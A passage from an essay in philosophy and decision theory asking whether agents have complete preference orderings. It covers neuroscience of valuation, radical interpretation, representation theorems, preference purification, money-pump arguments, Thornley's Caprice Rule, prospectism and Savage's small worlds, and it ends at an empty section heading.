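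The evidence from brain damage is also mixed. According to Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex can still learn which objects bring rewards, but they have trouble when the value of a reward changes. A healthy monkey that has eaten its fill of its favourite food usually switches to objects that bring another food, while a monkey with damage to the central part of the region tends to keep choosing the favourite. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, similarly note that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced. These researchers favour the view that the region represents the structure of a task, which the animal can use to predict value among other things. Barack describes problems for this view too,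 since monkeys with extensive damage have managed a task that required them to track an unmarked change of strategy. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* also notes that damaging or silencing the region has had conflicting effects on choice.

Like Jack after a large dinner, the monkey stops wanting its favourite food when it is full. It can't be relying on a fixed value for the food, so it must take account of its present state. Many neuroscientists who think the brain represents values accept this, and hold that the brain computes values when they become relevant instead of storing them. If they are right, a neuron whose activity tracks the value of an offer shows that the monkey is evaluating the offer at that moment. Most recordings of this kind begin once a good is in front of the animal, so they reveal little about which comparisons it could make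 before then.

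## Can an ideal ordering settle what an agent prefers?

An advocate of the implied-ordering view can say that Jack's preferences are whatever ordering an ideal standard selects, given his existing attitudes and dispositions. She doesn't have to find that ordering in his brain. People reason this way in simple cases. Suppose two suppliers sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and a customer picks the more expensive one by mistake. Hardly anyone would conclude that she prefers to pay more. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept this example, although they are sceptical of most claims like it. They point out that price gives an objective ranking of the tariffs, whatever the customer thinks of them.

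Nothing similar ranks Jack's 16 worlds, so the ideal standard has to come from somewhere else. It could be the ordering that makes the best sense of his conduct, a coherent completion of the preferences he has, or the ordering he would form if he knew everything and could reason without limit.

### The best interpretation

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who must work out what Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him, including his history and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. Roughly, under Lewis's principles, she should ascribe beliefs and desires that make Karl's behaviour rational and are close to those we would have had in his place. An advocate of the implied-ordering view can add that Jack has whatever preferences the best interpretation of him contains. He could then have a complete ordering without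 having worked through it, just as he can speak grammatically without having worked through the rules.

Decision theory seems to support this approach. According to Savage's theorem and others like it, if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, a theorist can represent her as maximising expected utility with only one probability function and one utility function, though the choice of the utility function's zero and unit is arbitrary. So it seems an interpreter could infer the agent's beliefs and desires from her preferences.

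But as Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), the theorems show only that such a representation exists. One could represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, which they understand as dispositions to act, stay the same. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain plan would do so, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Since the theorem takes only his preferences into account, applying it yields his old beliefs and desires, which he no longer has.

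A follower of Lewis could reply that Holmes's condition is impossible, because having a desire partly consists in being disposed to act on it. Meacham and Weisberg answer that the theorem doesn't provide this assumption, and they doubt that anyone can defend it in the form the theorem needs. People's preferences don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. For example, many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. A theorist could claim that people satisfy the conditions approximately, but rival theories of choice fit the evidence better. She could also define "utility" as whatever number the theorem produces, but she would then need to show that this number has something to do with what people want.

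A more cautious claim is that if someone's preferences did satisfy the conditions, the theorem would describe her beliefs and desires correctly. Of these proposals, this is the closest to the implied-ordering view, because it concerns an ideal version of the agent. Meacham and Weisberg object that nobody has evidence about such people. A person could satisfy the conditions in many ways, some of which involve no numerical degrees of belief or desire. They compare the claim to saying that if humans were perfect utilitarians, they would have no bodily desires. Losing those desires is one way to become a perfect utilitarian, but an exceptionally strong will might also be enough.

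Even someone with ideal preferences could have different attitudes from those in the standard representation. If p is the probability she assigns to an event, a theorist can replace it with 1/(1 − p) − 2. Probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 then become −1, 0 and 8. These numbers break every rule of probability, but they put events in the same order, and with a suitably different decision rule they yield the same preferences. Elliott, in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, agrees with Lewis that a person's choices radically underdetermine her beliefs and desires. *Realism and representations in decision theory* adds that representations that yield the same preferences sometimes differ only in wording and sometimes describe different states of mind.

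If a full set of preferences doesn't determine the attitudes behind it, Jack's two comparisons certainly don't determine the other 118.

But Lewis's interpreter knows more than Jack's choices. She also knows how his brain works and what he would do in situations that never arise. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) adds that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way", because Karl is not the only being of his kind. With all this information, she could ascribe to Jack many preferences he has never formed. If his dislike of being overfull would lead him to choose one scoop when wearing his suit, a good interpretation should include that preference.

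But suppose nothing in Jack favours either dieting or risking his suit. Two interpretations that differ only on this point then make equally good sense of his behaviour. If most people in his place would rather diet, the principle that he should resemble us favours the interpretation on which he would too. That is a sensible guess about a stranger whose preference we don't know, but if there is no preference to discover, it only reflects what other people prefer. The interpreter could instead accept that there is no unique best interpretation. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says the indeterminacy of interpretation implies this about meanings and beliefs in general. Jack would then have no preference between the two options.

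### Counting the completions

Another candidate for the ideal standard comes from Jeffrey's requirement, also defended by the philosopher James Joyce, that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible. This is a requirement of rationality, and it doesn't imply that the agent already has the preferences that would fill her gaps. Proponents of the implied-ordering view make the further claim that she already has them.

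An ideal ordering can plausibly settle what an agent prefers when every coherent completion of her preferences agrees. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea and has never thought about coin tosses. If her completed preferences must satisfy the independence axiom, they all rank a toss that could win her coffee above the same toss with tea as the prize. Ascribing this preference to her doesn't require choosing between completions, and she could probably work it out in a moment.

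Most of the time, though, the completions disagree. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and c to d, and has made no other comparisons. Four items have 24 strict orderings, and each of her two preferences rules out half of those that remain, which leaves six:

- a, b, c, d
- a, c, b, d
- a, c, d, b
- c, a, b, d
- c, a, d, b
- c, d, a, b

In three of them a is above c, and in the other three c is above a. With n separate pairs of this kind, there are (2n)!/2ⁿ possible strict orderings. Five pairs, or ten items, allow 10!/2⁵ = 113,400. Singling out one of these could take 17 more yes-or-no answers, and the agent has given only five. Likewise, Jack's two comparisons supply only 2 of the roughly 44 bits needed to order his 16 worlds. The rest would have to come from something else about him or from the theorist.

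Five of the six orderings put a above d, but this isn't evidence that the agent prefers a to d now, because she may not have a preference between them. The majority reflects only the number of ways to arrange four letters. It might still be a reasonable guide to what she would say if someone made her rank everything.

Lyle Zynda's view of degrees of belief suggests a way to avoid choosing between completions. According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda holds that the only real features of someone's beliefs are those that every representation of her preferences shares. They object that this leaves out how much more likely she thinks one thing is than another, which affects, for instance, how long she needs to think before betting. The objection is weaker against a bare ordering, which doesn't include strengths. A theorist could therefore ascribe to the agent only the comparisons on which all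 her completions agree.

This solution avoids the arbitrariness, but it no longer gives a complete ordering. The six orderings above agree only that a is better than b and c is better than d. In general, if transitivity is the only condition on completions, they agree only on the agent's own preferences and what follows from these by transitivity. When Jack has the rule about scoops and the three wishes, his completions agree only on the 74 pairs that these settle. Extra requirements such as the independence axiom can increase the agreement, but they can't determine how a diet compares with a suit for someone who hasn't weighed the two.

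### Which gaps can an ideal ordering fill?

Whether a completion describes the agent depends on which of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's three kinds of gap it fills. Some gaps have only one resolution. For example, the flat-hunter with ten numbers may not know which of two flats she prefers until she adds up their scores. Her numbers already determine the answer, so an ideal ordering can fill this gap correctly.

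If a gap in an agent's preferences could be resolved in several ways, an ideal ordering can fill it only by including one of them. Jack could come to rank dieting above risking his suit, or the reverse, without misunderstanding anything about himself. An ordering that includes either preference describes one person he could become, and ascribing the opposite preference to him would be just as accurate.

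Some gaps may have no resolution. The person who can't compare the pyramids with the panda might still be unable to after learning everything about both and thinking for years. If so, a complete ordering would describe her preferences less accurately than one that left the gap in place.

### Full information and unlimited reasoning

The most familiar ideal ordering is the one the agent would have with better information and better reasoning. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who described the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. This standard can correct mistakes. For example, Sam would not have eaten the wasabi if she had known what it was.

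However, information does less to fill gaps in an agent's preferences between possible worlds than between options. Sam needed information because she didn't know which outcome her choice would bring. A description of a possible world already includes every fact the agent could care about. When Jack compares the world in which he diets with the world in which he risks his suit, he can't be missing a fact about what happens in either. Learning more about what dieting is like could change his mind. But if he knows this well enough and still has no view, he lacks a way to weigh the diet against the suit.

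Unlimited reasoning could also change what the agent cares about. A woman might enjoy an evening of chess more than a concert. But a version of her who could analyse every position completely would find the game as dull as noughts and crosses, and might prefer the concert. We could learn little about the woman herself from that preference. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly objects that a self with radically different mental capacities is "a different individual altogether" and can't judge his welfare.

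A defender can instead ask what the idealised woman would want her actual, limited self to do. She might well recommend chess. But she has to take the actual woman's enjoyment into account, so her advice depends on attitudes the actual woman already has. Where those attitudes don't settle what the actual woman should do, the idealised woman has to rely on her own weighting, and her advice may be good, but she would be telling the actual woman what to prefer.

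The order in which someone reflects may also affect the result. Suppose a woman prefers a week in Rome to a week in Paris, and a new bicycle to a new sofa. She has never settled how the holidays compare with the purchases, but she is slightly inclined to favour Paris over the bicycle and the sofa over Rome. Either inclination alone is consistent with her settled preferences, but adding both creates a cycle: Rome over Paris, Paris over the bicycle, the bicycle over the sofa, and the sofa over Rome.

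If she considers Paris and the bicycle first and adopts the preference she is inclined towards, transitivity gives her the ordering Rome, Paris, bicycle, sofa. If she starts with the sofa and Rome, she ends up with bicycle, sofa, Rome, Paris. The two orderings disagree on every comparison between a holiday and a purchase, though she started with the same attitudes and made no logical error in either case.

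With unlimited reasoning, the woman would notice the conflict before adopting either inclination. If one were stronger, she could keep that one whatever order she thought in. But if they were equally strong, she couldn't use logic or further facts to decide which to give up. The groups in the noise experiment, which started from different anchors and kept giving different prices, may be a real case of this. A defender could count only the preferences she would reach in every order of reflection. Here those are Rome over Paris and the bicycle over the sofa, which she had at the start.

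### Purified preferences

The same dispute matters in welfare economics, which usually judges policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. This is difficult if preferences depend on apparently irrelevant details. In one experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who decided whether to sell a mug they had just received valued it at a median of $7.12. It would be hard to justify such a large difference or to say which price is mistaken.

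Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct the preferences people would act on if they reasoned without error. Hausman calls this preference purification. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Cass Sunstein want policymakers to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They treat a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

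Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker turned the idea into a statistical method. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments conflict with expected utility theory. The doctor fits the answers with a model that allows for distorted probabilities and extra weight on losses. She then replaces the estimates of these two biases with the values that expected utility theory requires, and uses the corrected model to choose. The model can rank treatments the patient never considered, so it is a practical version of the implied ordering.

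Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats each person as an inner rational agent inside a psychological shell. The shell contains everything psychologists have discovered about attention, framing and temptation, and it distorts what the inner agent wants. Purifiers offer no psychology of the inner agent and assume that its reasoning produces consistent preferences. Infante and colleagues object that the method only makes sense if people have a hidden ability to reason their way to preferences that don't depend on context, and nobody has explained how this ability works. They don't accuse economists of literally believing in an inner agent. They cite Kahneman's point that choices consistent with the standard theory need a psychological explanation as much as choices that violate it.

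One reply identifies the inner agent with what psychologists call System 2, the slow and reflective part of the mind, unlike the fast and automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues answer that System 2 probably evolved later, to help System 1 when it gets into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect System 2 to form a complete set of preferences by itself.

They illustrate the objection with Joe, who visits a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, depending on which is nearer the front. He would pay a little extra for the one in front. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also has perfect reasoning, memory and self-control, and all published information, so he knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But nothing guarantees that there is a correct formula for combining these considerations into an overall ranking. If his reasoning leaves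 the question open, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination to take whichever dessert is in front. His choices would then depend on how the desserts were displayed, even though he had made no mistake.

This conclusion depends on the claim that good reasoning need not rank every pair of options. Many philosophers deny that a rational agent must have complete preferences, but if rationality does require them, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference between cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. Infante and colleagues remark that this preference is latent in Joe "only in the most tenuous sense". They are right, because a second SuperReasoner with the same feelings and information could invent the opposite one.

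The argument doesn't show that purification always fails. The customer who chose the more expensive tariff had a preference that her mistake concealed, and Joe may be sure that he prefers fruit but get distracted by the cake. Infante and colleagues also acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. Their objection is strongest against the assumption that a hidden preference exists for every pair of options.

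### Is there a neutral way to pay attention?

Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, asks whether psychology could supply the missing account. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. Sugden explains that hungry people pay more attention to qualities such as energy, which a Mars bar has more of than an apple. This explains the choice without mentioning a true preference between the snacks.

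To find a true preference, a theorist would have to say how much attention each quality deserves. Giving every quality equal attention doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how one counts the qualities. Suppose a worker scores the Mars bar 3 points above the apple for energy, and the apple 2 points above the Mars bar for its effect on diet. With equal weights, the Mars bar wins by 1 point. But if the effect on diet is split into health and slimness, and the apple is 2 points better on each, the apple wins by 1 point. The theorist also can't define the right amount of attention as the amount that reveals the true preference, because that would be circular.

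A similar problem affects a model of consumer choice by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer. In the model, a consumer free of distortions values a good at its quality minus its price, while a real consumer gives too much weight to whichever of the two stands out. Sugden imagines someone who rates a $10 Austrian wine 6 out of 10 and a $20 French wine 9 out of 10. Quality minus price is −4 for the Austrian wine and −11 for the French, so without distortions she would prefer the Austrian. If she had instead rated the wines 60 and 90 out of 100, the values would be 50 and 70, and she would prefer the French.

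Bordalo and colleagues say they measure quality in dollars, which would remove the ambiguity. But someone who can put a price on the quality of a wine has already decided how to trade quality against money. The model therefore includes from the start the preference we were meant to discover through purification. This starting point may be reasonable for an experienced wine buyer, but it isn't for someone who has never made such a trade-off.

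### Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences

Fumagalli thinks these criticisms cast doubt on ideal preferences but not on what he calls informed preferences. These are the preferences people can form from accurate information and careful judgement about their options. They needn't reflect complete information or be perfectly consistent. He argues that people's welfare consists in satisfying their informed preferences.

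Fumagalli replies to Infante and colleagues that informed preferences don't require an inner agent. His conditions concern how accurate and consistent the preferences are, not the mental process that produces them. An economist can therefore check whether a shopper's preferences are transitive without supposing that a perfectly rational shopper is hidden inside her. This is a good answer to the objection about psychology, but it doesn't show that an agent has an informed preference between every pair of options.

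The method that Fumagalli uses as an illustration doesn't require that assumption either. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel count one option as unambiguously better than another if people never choose the second when the first is available. If the choice varies with irrelevant circumstances, and nobody can show that one of the choices was a mistake, they leave the options unranked. Suppose a student is offered either a mug or a whole-dollar amount from $1 to $10. She takes the mug over $3 or less, and the money if it is $4 or more. When she already owns the mug, she keeps it if offered $7 or less and sells it for $8 or more. The method ranks the mug above $1 to $3 and below $8 to $10, but doesn't rank it against $4 to $7.

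Fumagalli regards such bounds as a success because they let economists evaluate some policies despite inconsistent choices. He adds that other evidence can help economists identify mistakes, such as eye-tracking data that show whether people looked at all the options, or questions that test whether they understood them. But if the student looked carefully and understood everything, the four amounts in the middle probably reflect a real gap in her preferences.

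Fumagalli also cites experiments in which people who realise that their choices are intransitive are willing to revise them. This suggests that they accept transitivity as a standard, but transitivity doesn't determine which revision to make. The stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can become consistent by reversing any one of the three preferences. The resulting order is ABC, BCA or CAB, so any of the stamps could come first. Looking for the smallest change doesn't settle which order to adopt, because each revision reverses only one preference.

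### What the agent prefers and what it should prefer

Suppose Jack orders two scoops without knowing that the ice cream contains nuts, to which he is allergic. If he knew, he would prefer none. His informed preference is an excellent guide to what is good for him, but his actual preference explains why he ordered. He also has a lasting wish not to be ill, which would make him cancel the order as soon as he found out. His informed preference follows from this wish and the new information, so it gives no reason to think he has preferences that his attitudes don't determine.

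Fumagalli defends a claim about what is good for people, that satisfying their informed preferences makes them better off. Hausman and Michael McPherson hold instead that someone's preferences are only evidence of what is good for her, and only when she aims at her own benefit and judges it well. Either view could be correct even if nobody had a complete ordering. An economist could have good reasons to fill gaps in a patient's preferences when a doctor has to act. The treatment recommended on that basis might be best for the patient even if the patient did not prefer it.

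Some philosophers argue that people ought to satisfy the conditions of a representation theorem, and therefore ought to maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this shows only that people ought to be representable as maximising expected utility. In their example, Jones would maximise his expected utility by drinking the aged whisky in front of him, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. If his preferences match those of some puritan who does maximise expected utility, Jones meets the theorem's conditions even though he acts against his own desires.

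Savage found a conflict between his actual preferences and his own theory. The French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices between gambles, with prizes that depend on a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

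Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. When he set the gambles out by ticket, he saw that within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 give the same outcome under both gambles. On the other eleven tickets, gamble 1 is the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 is the same as gamble 4. His theory therefore required him to prefer both 1 and 3 or both 2 and 4.

If an ideal ordering described what Savage already preferred, he would have had no inconsistent preferences to correct. But he did have them, so he could treat his theory as a standard and ask whether to revise them. The axioms don't determine which of the two consistent patterns to adopt. Savage thought that a person in this position has to decide by reflection, and that deduction will usually help little.

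## How can an agent choose when its preferences have gaps?

If only the preferences an agent has formed count, its preferences have gaps for most pairs of possible worlds. Standard decision theory can't advise such an agent, because the advice depends on a utility function that theorists can construct only from complete preferences. According to a well-known argument, the gaps are also irrational, because people can exploit an agent that has them.

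Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, think gaps in preferences can be rational. In one of their examples, someone has no preference between bowling and a picnic, and still has none after learning that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. They also argue that an agent's actions have infinitely many possible outcomes, and that keeping preferences over all of them coherent might take infinite computing power. Rationality can't require what nobody can do, so it can't require complete preferences. This second argument doesn't justify every gap, because most people could settle on bowling or a picnic if they had to.

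### The money pump

A woman prefers the picnic at the old fare (A) to the picnic at the new fare (A⁻), but has no preference between bowling (B) and either picnic. She has A when a friend offers to swap it for B. She has nothing against the swap, so she accepts. The friend then offers her A⁻ in exchange for B, and she accepts again. She now has A⁻, although she could have kept A.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses arguments of this kind to defend completeness and the other axioms of expected utility theory. The agent has to know in advance what decisions she will face, so that she can't blame her loss on a surprise. Bales and his co-authors describe a repeating version in which the agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to exchange B for a slightly better B⁺, swaps B⁺ for A, and starts again.

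The stamp collector prefers each stamp to the one she gives up for it, so she goes round the circle because of her preferences. The woman can make both swaps without going against her preferences, but she doesn't prefer to make either. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes an agent whose preferences compel it to accept a sure loss from one that might accept it. The woman is only in the second position, so she can protect herself with a policy for choosing when she has no preference.

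In a comment on John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes such a policy, under which an agent never settles on an option worse than one it has already turned down. When the woman chose bowling, she turned down A. Since A⁻ is worse than A, she now refuses it and goes bowling.

If her preferences are transitive, this policy never makes her take something she likes less than an option it forbids. Suppose the policy forbids A⁻, and C is an option she likes less than A⁻. She prefers A to A⁻ and A⁻ to C, so she prefers A to C, and the policy forbids C too. But to protect herself, the stamp collector has to stop trading, which means refusing a stamp that she prefers to her own.

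### Should past choices matter?

One objection is that the old fare is no longer available when the woman has to choose between B and A⁻. If she has no preference between those two, it seems odd that an option she can no longer have should rule one of them out. Gustafsson's book includes a chapter against resolute choice, the idea that an agent should stick to an earlier plan even when she would now choose differently. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent but argues that agents aren't rationally required to be resolute, because rationality applies to each action separately and not to a series of actions.

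This argument helps the woman less than it may seem, but it doesn't show that her policy is irrational either. If rationality applies only to single actions, she may accept both swaps, since each is rational. She then loses ten cents without acting irrationally, so the loss can't show that her preferences are irrational. If rationality also applies to series of actions, it can require her to follow the policy. A defender of completeness must explain why the series counts against her preferences when she isn't allowed to consider it in choosing. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises a similar question about Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences, namely why the agent doesn't look at the whole sequence of trades.

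The policy can still fail an agent who doesn't know what options she will have later. Suppose the woman turns down the picnic, then turns down bowling, and then finds that the only options left are slightly more expensive versions of each. Each is worse than the version she turned down, so the policy forbids both. She would have avoided this by taking the bowling, but she had no reason to take it unless she expected the prices to rise.

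### How much does she have to remember?

To follow the policy, an agent must remember options she has turned down, but not necessarily all of them. If she has turned down both A and A⁻, she only needs to remember A, because anything worse than A⁻ is also worse than A. An agent with complete preferences could remember only the best option she had turned down. An agent with gaps in her preferences may need to remember several, since she may be unable to rank them.

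Suppose the flat-hunter has only her ten rules, each of which ranks having a feature above lacking it, other things being equal. She can't rank the 252 possible flats with exactly five of the ten features against one another. If she turned them all down, she would need to remember all 252, which would take 2,520 bits at ten bits each. With 150 features, the longest possible list has about 10⁴⁴ entries, but nobody gets that many offers. Someone who turned down ten options a day for fifty years would have 182,500 to remember. At 150 bits each, they would fill less than 3 per cent of the memory that Pollock assumes people have.

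So storage is less of a difficulty than saying what counts as turning something down. A shopper who buys a loaf passes up thousands of other things, most of which never cross her mind. If they all counted, she would have to remember options she has never thought about. The policy is workable only if it is limited to options she has considered, but then someone can still exploit her through the ones she overlooked.

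A simpler policy is to swap what one has only for something one prefers. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler recommends this as the easiest protection for agents who can't judge between their options, since it requires no memory of past offers. He also uses it to explain why people often stick with what they have, which behavioural economists usually treat as a bias. If the students who had just received a mug had a gap between it and a few dollars, it made sense for them to keep the mug.

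An agent who never swaps without a preference can miss improvements. Suppose the woman has A, and her friend will offer her a better picnic, A⁺, but only in exchange for bowling. She won't swap A for bowling, so she ends up with A when she could have had A⁺. Thornley's fuller proposal, which he calls the Caprice Rule, avoids this by requiring the agent to look ahead. It treats an agent with gaps as having several utility functions, which disagree about the options she can't rank. She should not make a series of trades if another available series has a result at least as good on every function and better on at least one. She can choose arbitrarily among the rest. The woman would then accept the bowling to get A⁺.

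### Would the agent fill its own gaps?

A reader of Thornley's comment suspected that the Caprice Rule would fill the gaps in an agent's preferences over time, because each choice restricts later ones. Thornley replied that an agent following his rule would have complete preferences only after choosing among a very wide range of options, which might never happen. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a related rule, under which an agent compares its available plans before acting. One commenter objected that this just fills all the gaps at the first step.

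But acting as if one had a preference is different from having it. After the woman has swapped the picnic for bowling, she refuses A⁻, as though she preferred B to A⁻. If she had started with bowling and swapped it for the picnic, she would have kept the picnic if offered slightly more expensive bowling. A mentalist can say that her preferences are the same in both cases and only the order of the offers differs, while a behaviourist who looked at her later choices might ascribe different preferences to her.

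Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps would want to commit itself to fuller preferences. They imagine sharing a pizza, with each able to veto a change of topping. Wentworth likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while Lorell likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

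Suppose that on 40 days out of 100 Wentworth and Lorell have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy, and on the other 60 they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. Wentworth vetoes the first swap and Lorell the second, so they eat mushroom on 40 days and anchovy on 60. They could sign a contract in which Wentworth gives up his veto and Lorell has a 2/3 chance of losing his. On average, they would then eat anchovy on 60 days, as before, and pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom, on the other 40. A single agent torn between two considerations could make the same kind of commitment.

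Thornley, who hopes to use preference gaps to design AI systems that people can shut down, objects that Wentworth and Lorell's agent looks ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades. If it can foresee the later trades, the Caprice Rule already protects it. If it can't, it never finds out what it missed and so has no reason to change. Wentworth answers that an agent can care about the future without knowing which trades it will bring. This is a good answer, because on a mushroom day the pair may not know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni later but can still know how often such offers come.

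The benefit of a commitment depends on what the agent expects. Thornley imagines two equally likely situations, one in which choosing A over B is a mistake and one in which choosing B over A is a mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of making a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is, so committing to A or B makes no difference. When a commitment does help, the best one depends partly on the offers the agent expects. Two agents who care about the same things could therefore have good reason to fill their gaps in opposite ways. The argument gives them a reason to form new preferences, but it doesn't show that they already had those preferences.

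### Choosing when the outcome is uncertain

So far the agent has known what each option would bring. Caspar Hare, whose work Bales and colleagues discuss, asks what an agent with gaps in her preferences should do when she doesn't know this. Suppose she has no preference between two items, A and B, and adding a dollar to either one wouldn't give her a preference. A coin toss decides which item goes into the left box and which into the right, and she can't see inside. She then sees someone add a dollar to the right box. Must she take that box?

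Hare leans towards a rule he calls prospectism, which permits an action if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent completion of the agent's preferences. On one completion, A might be worth 10, B 4 and the dollar 1. The right box is then worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 5 = 8, and the left box 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The right box is also worth 1 more if the values of A and B are swapped. It has the higher expected utility on every other completion too, so prospectism requires her to take it.

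Bales and colleagues disagree. If A is in the right box, she is choosing between A with a dollar and B. If B is in the right box, she is choosing between B with a dollar and A. She has no preference in either case, so however the coin landed, neither box gives her a worse outcome than the other. Under their proposed principle, Competitiveness, an action is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. She may therefore take either box.

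They contrast this with a game that has only one box. The coin decides whether it contains A or B, and she can take it with or without a dollar. Now she has to take the dollar, because in each state she gets the same item either way. Prospectism treats the two games alike, since the chances of getting each outcome are the same. Bales and colleagues reply that the dollar is clearly worth taking in the one-box game however likely A is, and they test whether the same holds with two boxes. Suppose a die replaces the coin, and A goes into the right box only on a six. The results are as follows:

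| Chance that A is in the right box | Value of A | Value of B | Right box | Left box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 1/6 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 1/6 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

With the die, each box is the better choice on one of the completions, so prospectism permits both. Prospectism therefore requires taking the dollar only when the chances are almost exactly equal.

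Hare also argues that the agent has a reason to take the right box, the dollar, and no reason to take the left. Bales and colleagues reply with a case in which counting reasons one by one is a mistake. A woman has lost everything in a fire, and a charity offers her a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. She can't rank the vouchers on their own, but she would much prefer a casual voucher with a free suit to anything that includes the suit voucher. If a coin lands heads, the right box holds the suit voucher, a suit and a dollar, and the left box holds the casual voucher and a suit. If it lands tails, the right box holds the casual voucher and a dollar, and the left box holds the suit voucher. Each box gives her the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box has a dollar. But she should take the left box, because only that box can give her the casual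 voucher and a suit together.

This shows that reasons can't always be counted separately, but A, B and the dollar in Hare's game don't interact in this way. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the opposite verdict on such cases. They hold that an agent must prefer one gamble to another if the first gives her the same chances of outcomes she prefers. On their view, she must therefore prefer the right box, which gives her an even chance of A with a dollar or B with a dollar, to the left box, which gives her an even chance of A or B. They also reject the argument that she may take the left box because she would have no preference if she could see inside.

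Prospectism seems stronger when she plays many times. If she always takes the right box, she can expect about as many of each item as if she always took the left, plus a dollar each time. In a single game, Bales and colleagues' reasoning is harder to dismiss. In either case, prospectism uses completions only to test an action, so she can apply it without having the preferences in any completion, and its supporters don't have to say that one of them is really hers.

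Rules like these rarely leave an agent unable to choose, but they can give her little guidance. If she has a preference gap between the outcomes of two actions in every state, Competitiveness permits both actions. An agent who had formed hardly any preferences would be permitted to do almost anything. It would therefore help if she had fewer comparisons to make.

### Small worlds

Savage knew that nobody could plan a whole life in advance. He compared two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", and said that following the first to its logical extreme would be ridiculous, because a person would have to choose now between all possible policies for the rest of her life. He thought people should instead apply his theory to small worlds, which are problems simplified by leaving most things out.

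His best-known example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has one more, which may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. There are two states, since the egg is either good or rotten. Each action has a different outcome in each state, so there are six outcomes, including a six-egg omelette, a six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash, and no omelette. To rank them, she has to compare only 15 pairs, which she can easily do.

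The small world leaves out details such as who is coming to breakfast and whether the cook has any more eggs. Even "a six-egg omelette" can turn out well or badly depending on such details. Savage therefore treated each outcome in a small world as something like an act with still uncertain results in a larger world.

The difficulty is knowing which small world to use. In Savage's example, Jones is deciding whether to buy a sedan or a convertible. Suppose he treats both as certain pleasures and values the convertible at 10 and the sedan at 8. He then remembers that he will enjoy the convertible only if he can take a long holiday somewhere warm. Suppose he gives this a 30 per cent chance, and values the convertible at 14 with the holiday and 5 without it. Its value is then 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.7, so he should buy the sedan.

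The simple description would have been good enough if Jones had valued the convertible at 7.7 from the start. But he could check this only by using the more detailed description, which the simple one was meant to let him avoid. He could also consider inflation or illness, and either might change the answer again. Savage admitted that he could give no general criteria for choosing a small world and suspected that it was a matter of judgement and experience. Experience can help with cars and omelettes, but it helps less in a situation the agent has never been in, where she is also most likely to have gaps in her preferences.

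### Ranking what the agent can represent

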